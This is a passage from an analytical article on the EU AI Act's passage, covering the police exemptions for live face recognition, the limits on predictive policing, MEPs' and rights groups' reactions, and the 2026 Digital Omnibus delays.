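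They also found gaps, one of which concerned how a system qualifies as high-risk. The Commission had proposed a list of sensitive fields, such as hiring, in which the duties would apply automatically. MEPs added a test that let the developer judge whether its product posed a significant risk. Access Now feared that this would turn the law into self-regulation, since a company selling software that ranks job applicants has an interest in finding it harmless. Kateřina Konečná of The Left made the same objection in the plenary. The European Civic Forum's *A missed opportunity* (2023) criticises MEPs for voting down measures on complaints and on representation for people whose rights AI had violated. The text included a right to complain, but the Forum did not think it sufficient.

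Migration drew the most criticism. MEPs had banned emotion recognition at borders, which would have covered lie detectors like those the EU had funded in the iBorderCtrl project. They had also put border surveillance and migration forecasting on the high-risk list. Access Now wanted further bans on software that scores the risk posed by individual migrants and on forecasts that authorities use to stop people from reaching Europe. It also objected to the long grace period for the EU's migration databases. In Amnesty International's *European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition* (2023), Mher Hakobyan welcomes the surveillance ban but calls the treatment of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers "concerning".

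Some members thought the text already went too far in this area. Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish EPP member, accused the left of wanting to stop AI that could help guard the borders and control migration.

The Charter's rights to privacy, data protection and a fair hearing apply to foreigners as well as EU citizens, so a system that wrongly marks an asylum seeker as dangerous can violate those rights, as can a false match at a railway station. López Aguilar did not mention migration in his speech, and he is not known to have replied to the groups' criticism of the mandate.

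## The final deal, the police exemptions and what followed, December 2023 to 2026

The Parliament and the governments agreed on the AI Act on the night of 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, later said the last round had taken 38 hours and was the longest trilogue in the EU's history. Spain held the Council presidency, so a government led by López Aguilar's party negotiated for the member states.

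Police powers were among the last points in dispute. *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists the exceptions for law enforcement and national security as one of two issues that had stalled the talks over the previous month. A Euractiv newsletter, *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers’ Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023), reports that officials called a recess after 22 hours because Spain's proposal on law enforcement lacked a majority. The Parliament eventually accepted exceptions much like those it had voted down in June. No known account shows whether López Aguilar presided over its team that night.

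### What the Parliament gave up and kept

| Use of AI | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for law enforcement only, with three exceptions |
| Post identification | Ban, except for police investigating serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | Allowed as high-risk, with extra limits on police |
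| Predictive policing | Ban if based on profiling, location or past offences | Ban on predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people biometrically by sensitive traits | Ban | Ban, except for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, for example in policing |
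| Indiscriminate collection of faces for databases | Ban | Ban |

The Parliament lost the most ground on rules for police and border authorities. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* blames pressure from member states for the loss of the ban on emotion recognition in policing and migration. A border guard could therefore still use a lie detector like the one tested in the iBorderCtrl project, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The ban on live identification also does not cover private companies, though general data protection law still restricts their use of biometric data.

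The Parliament still gained a good deal compared with the Commission's proposal. The chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act contains more prohibitions than the Commission first considered. MEPs also kept rules for general-purpose models and a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, although that duty applies to fewer private companies than under the mandate.

### When police may scan faces live

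Under *Article 5* of the Act, police may use real-time identification in public places only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to find specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
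- to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The list has 16 types of crime, including murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The Commission's list was twice as long, and its threshold was a year lower. The terrorism exception is vaguer, and a government with a permanent terrorism alert could argue that an attack is always foreseeable. Its scope therefore depends heavily on what evidence judges demand before accepting that a threat is genuine.

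None of these purposes is enough by itself. A lawful search has to go through several steps.

1. The member state must pass a law that allows such searches. It may allow fewer than the Act does, or none.
2. The police must assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it afterwards, but the Act makes no such allowance for the assessment.
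3. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use. In an emergency the police may start first and ask within 24 hours.
4. The search must stay within limits on time, place and the people sought, and the police may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.
5. The police must notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products.

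If the judge refuses an emergency request, the police must stop using the system at once and delete the data and results. Deletion cannot undo what happened in the meantime, such as an officer stopping the wrong person. The Act also forbids basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

In Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, points to a possible way around these steps. Systems being tested in real-world conditions in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes, need neither a rights assessment nor registration, and he feared that police could use them in an emergency.

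The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, which leaves intelligence services largely outside it. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the ban on live identification covers only its use. A company can therefore still develop and sell the technology.

### Recordings and crime prediction

The rules for recordings are looser. Police who search them for a suspect or a convicted offender need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect, if they have objective facts linked to the offence. An officer can thus run a picture of a shoplifter through a police database without authorisation, a search that would have been illegal under the Parliament's mandate.

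Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes these searches as restricted to people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. The adopted text refers only to a criminal offence, without requiring that it be serious. It forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person. Police may not, for example, identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration merely to record who attended.

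The AI Act bans predictive policing based "solely" on profiling. Police may not use software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, debts and address. But they may use software to help assess a man whose fingerprints are on the broken window, since that suspicion already rests on facts. Between these cases, a police force could add a past arrest to the profile and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone.

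Crime forecasts about places are mostly outside the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that such forecasts do not, in principle, assess a specific individual. The feedback loop between patrols and crime records that worried MEPs in 2021 can therefore continue.

### An abducted child in a railway station

Suppose a man takes a six-year-old girl from a playground, and a witness sees them enter the main railway station. The police have a photograph of the girl and a usable picture of the man from a shop camera. The station's cameras can run face recognition.

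Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the police could have used live biometric identification to search for both of them if national law allowed it. The girl was a specific victim of crime, and kidnapping was one of the 32 listed offences. The police would normally have needed prior approval, but in an emergency they could have asked for it during or after the search, with no fixed deadline.

The June 2023 mandate would have ruled out live face recognition for both. Officers could still have watched the screens and sent the girl's photograph to station staff. Searching the recordings would have required a judge's authorisation in advance, even in an emergency. The mandate also allowed these searches only in connection with serious crimes listed in the EU treaties, which include human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children but not kidnapping as such. Without signs of a listed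 crime, a judge might have had to refuse. So Benifei's assurance that police could act "when the worst happens" may not have held for every abduction.

Under the final Act, if the country has a law allowing live face recognition and the police have already done their rights assessment, they can load the girl's photograph and start searching at once, then ask a judge for authorisation within 24 hours. They can also search for the man, under the separate exception for suspects. An officer has to check any match before acting on it, because another man travelling with his daughter may look similar. If the country has no such law, live face recognition is illegal, as it would have been under the mandate.

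The police can also search the recordings to see which train the two boarded. The rule requiring authorisation for such searches applies to suspects and convicted offenders, so as worded it does not seem to cover a search for the girl.

The final Act thus meets the EPP's demand for speed, at least for a police force that has prepared. But the system checks the face of every traveller in the station, and a judge might not review the case until the next day.

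### Rights groups, governments and MEPs on the deal

The governments argued that police needed to keep AI for essential work. The Council of the EU's *EU AI-Act* (2023) presents the exceptions as narrow, limited to cases involving victims of certain crimes, genuine threats such as terrorist attacks, and suspects in the most serious crimes. The governments also secured an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment.

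Rights groups thought the exceptions defeated the purpose of the ban. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* argues that the Act leaves most of the dangerous practices legal and, for the first time in the EU, sets conditions for using them. The coalition feared that these conditions would work as an instruction manual. But the Act does not itself authorise any police force to scan faces, and member states could pass laws allowing this before the Act existed. Its conditions therefore restrict governments that want live face recognition, even if they also make the technology easier to defend politically.

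The European Parliament's record of its debate on 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote, shows that even supporters of the deal regretted parts of it. Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for the liberals, said the Parliament could not get the member states to accept a ban on live biometric surveillance but had added important legal hurdles. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens said the law was weaker than the Parliament had wanted but much better than none, and that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible.

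His group colleague Patrick Breyer disagreed, summing up the exceptions as "einer gesucht, alle überwacht" (one person wanted, everyone watched). Both were describing the same cameras, which scan every face even when the police are looking for one person. The Act limits whom the police may look for and for how long, but it gives passers-by little protection during a lawful search.

Cornelia Ernst of The Left said a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the Parliament's ban, and she regretted the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, doubted that governments would use the exceptions in good faith, and cited Spain's use of the Pegasus spyware against Catalans. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, of the French far right, welcomed police use of AI to look for abduction victims and investigate possible Islamist attacks.

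Petar Vitanov, again speaking for the Socialists, blamed the Council for any shortcomings, saying it was "in debt with its citizens". He denied that they were there "because the European Parliament didn't fight".

### What López Aguilar said about the deal

López Aguilar is not known to have commented on the deal in December 2023, but Estrella Durá, a colleague in the Spanish Socialist delegation, did. Her *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) credits the Spanish presidency with an instrumental role and mentions the delegation's contribution.

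LIBE and IMCO approved the agreement on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. No statement by López Aguilar from that occasion is known either.

His first known remarks come from a forum at the Parliament in Brussels, which The Diplomat in Spain reported on 8 March 2024. He said the Act significantly affected rights including honour, personal dignity and the confidentiality of communications. Mentioning honour is typical of a Spanish constitutional lawyer, since Spain's constitution names it as a right and the Charter does not. He also said LIBE had worked to guarantee these freedoms and had argued for a ban on uses such as mass biometric recognition.

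He also repeated his point from June 2023 that rules arrive late: "Sabemos que la legislación siempre pasa por detrás de la realidad" (we know that legislation always runs behind reality). Legislators therefore had a duty, in his view, to follow events closely and respond with new rules. He wanted the Parliament to impose obligations on the technology giants' business model and, if necessary, penalties high enough to deter them.

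Four days after that report appeared, he spoke in the plenary debate, again as one of the members who had asked for the floor. He said the negotiations and the "ataques preventivos" (pre-emptive attacks) of the technology giants showed how difficult the task was. He said the law prohibited uses such as "el reconocimiento biométrico indiscriminado o la policía predictiva" (indiscriminate biometric recognition or predictive policing) and treated all uses that affect fundamental rights as high-risk. It also required, he said, an assessment of the impact on those rights, and transparency about deepfakes and copyrighted material.

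Some of this overstates the Act's protections. Police can still use software to predict where crime will happen, or to assess a person's risk of offending if profiling is only part of the assessment. A system can affect fundamental rights without counting as high-risk, because that category covers only listed fields and certain products, and a developer can sometimes exempt a system it considers harmless. The duty to assess a system's impact on rights falls mainly on public bodies and companies that provide public services.

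His phrase about biometric recognition is easier to defend. The word "indiscriminate" understated the Parliament's ban when he used it in June 2023, but it fits the final Act better because the Act lets police search for particular people. He did not mention the exceptions that allow this, and he is not known to have replied to the rights groups.

López Aguilar also spoke of resistance only from companies, whereas Vitanov and Hahn both said that the Council had obstructed the Parliament. Companies and governments both resisted, but the exceptions for the police came from the governments in the Council, which Spain chaired at the time.

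His one request was for something beyond the Act, a European agency that could enforce the technology giants' obligations with sanctions. He hoped the AI Office, which the Commission was setting up within its own services, would be the first step towards it.

The next day, 13 March 2024, the Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). López Aguilar's speech suggests that he supported it.

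### From adoption to the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. On 23 July, LIBE had elected Javier Zarzalejos by acclamation to succeed López Aguilar as its chair (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Zarzalejos supported the exceptions that the governments had obtained.

The bans, including the one on live identification, have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

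LIBE and IMCO again handled the file jointly, with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, as LIBE's rapporteur. The committees backed the Parliament's position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The Parliament reached a deal with the governments on 7 May 2026 and approved it on 16 June, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June.

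According to the European Parliament, the Omnibus moved the start of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. It also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. McNamara presented the result as gaining legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Arba Kokalari, IMCO's rapporteur from the EPP, spoke of "pressing the pause button".

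The Parliament had wanted to put its limits on police searches of recordings among the Act's bans, which took effect first. In the December 2023 deal, negotiators made them duties for high-risk systems instead, and the Omnibus later postponed those duties. The Act's requirement of a judge's authorisation and its rule against untargeted searches of recordings will therefore not bind police until December 2027. Until then, police are subject only to data protection law and their national rules. The Omnibus also postponed the general duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which López Aguilar had singled out in his speech.

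The Omnibus moved enforcement slightly in the direction he had hoped for by giving the AI Office a larger role in supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models. But the office is still part of the Commission, not a separate agency.

López Aguilar has made no known statement on the Omnibus. His Socialist group voted for the final text by 114 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Seven Socialists did not vote. If López Aguilar took part, he probably voted in favour, but the group's totals don't show how he voted.
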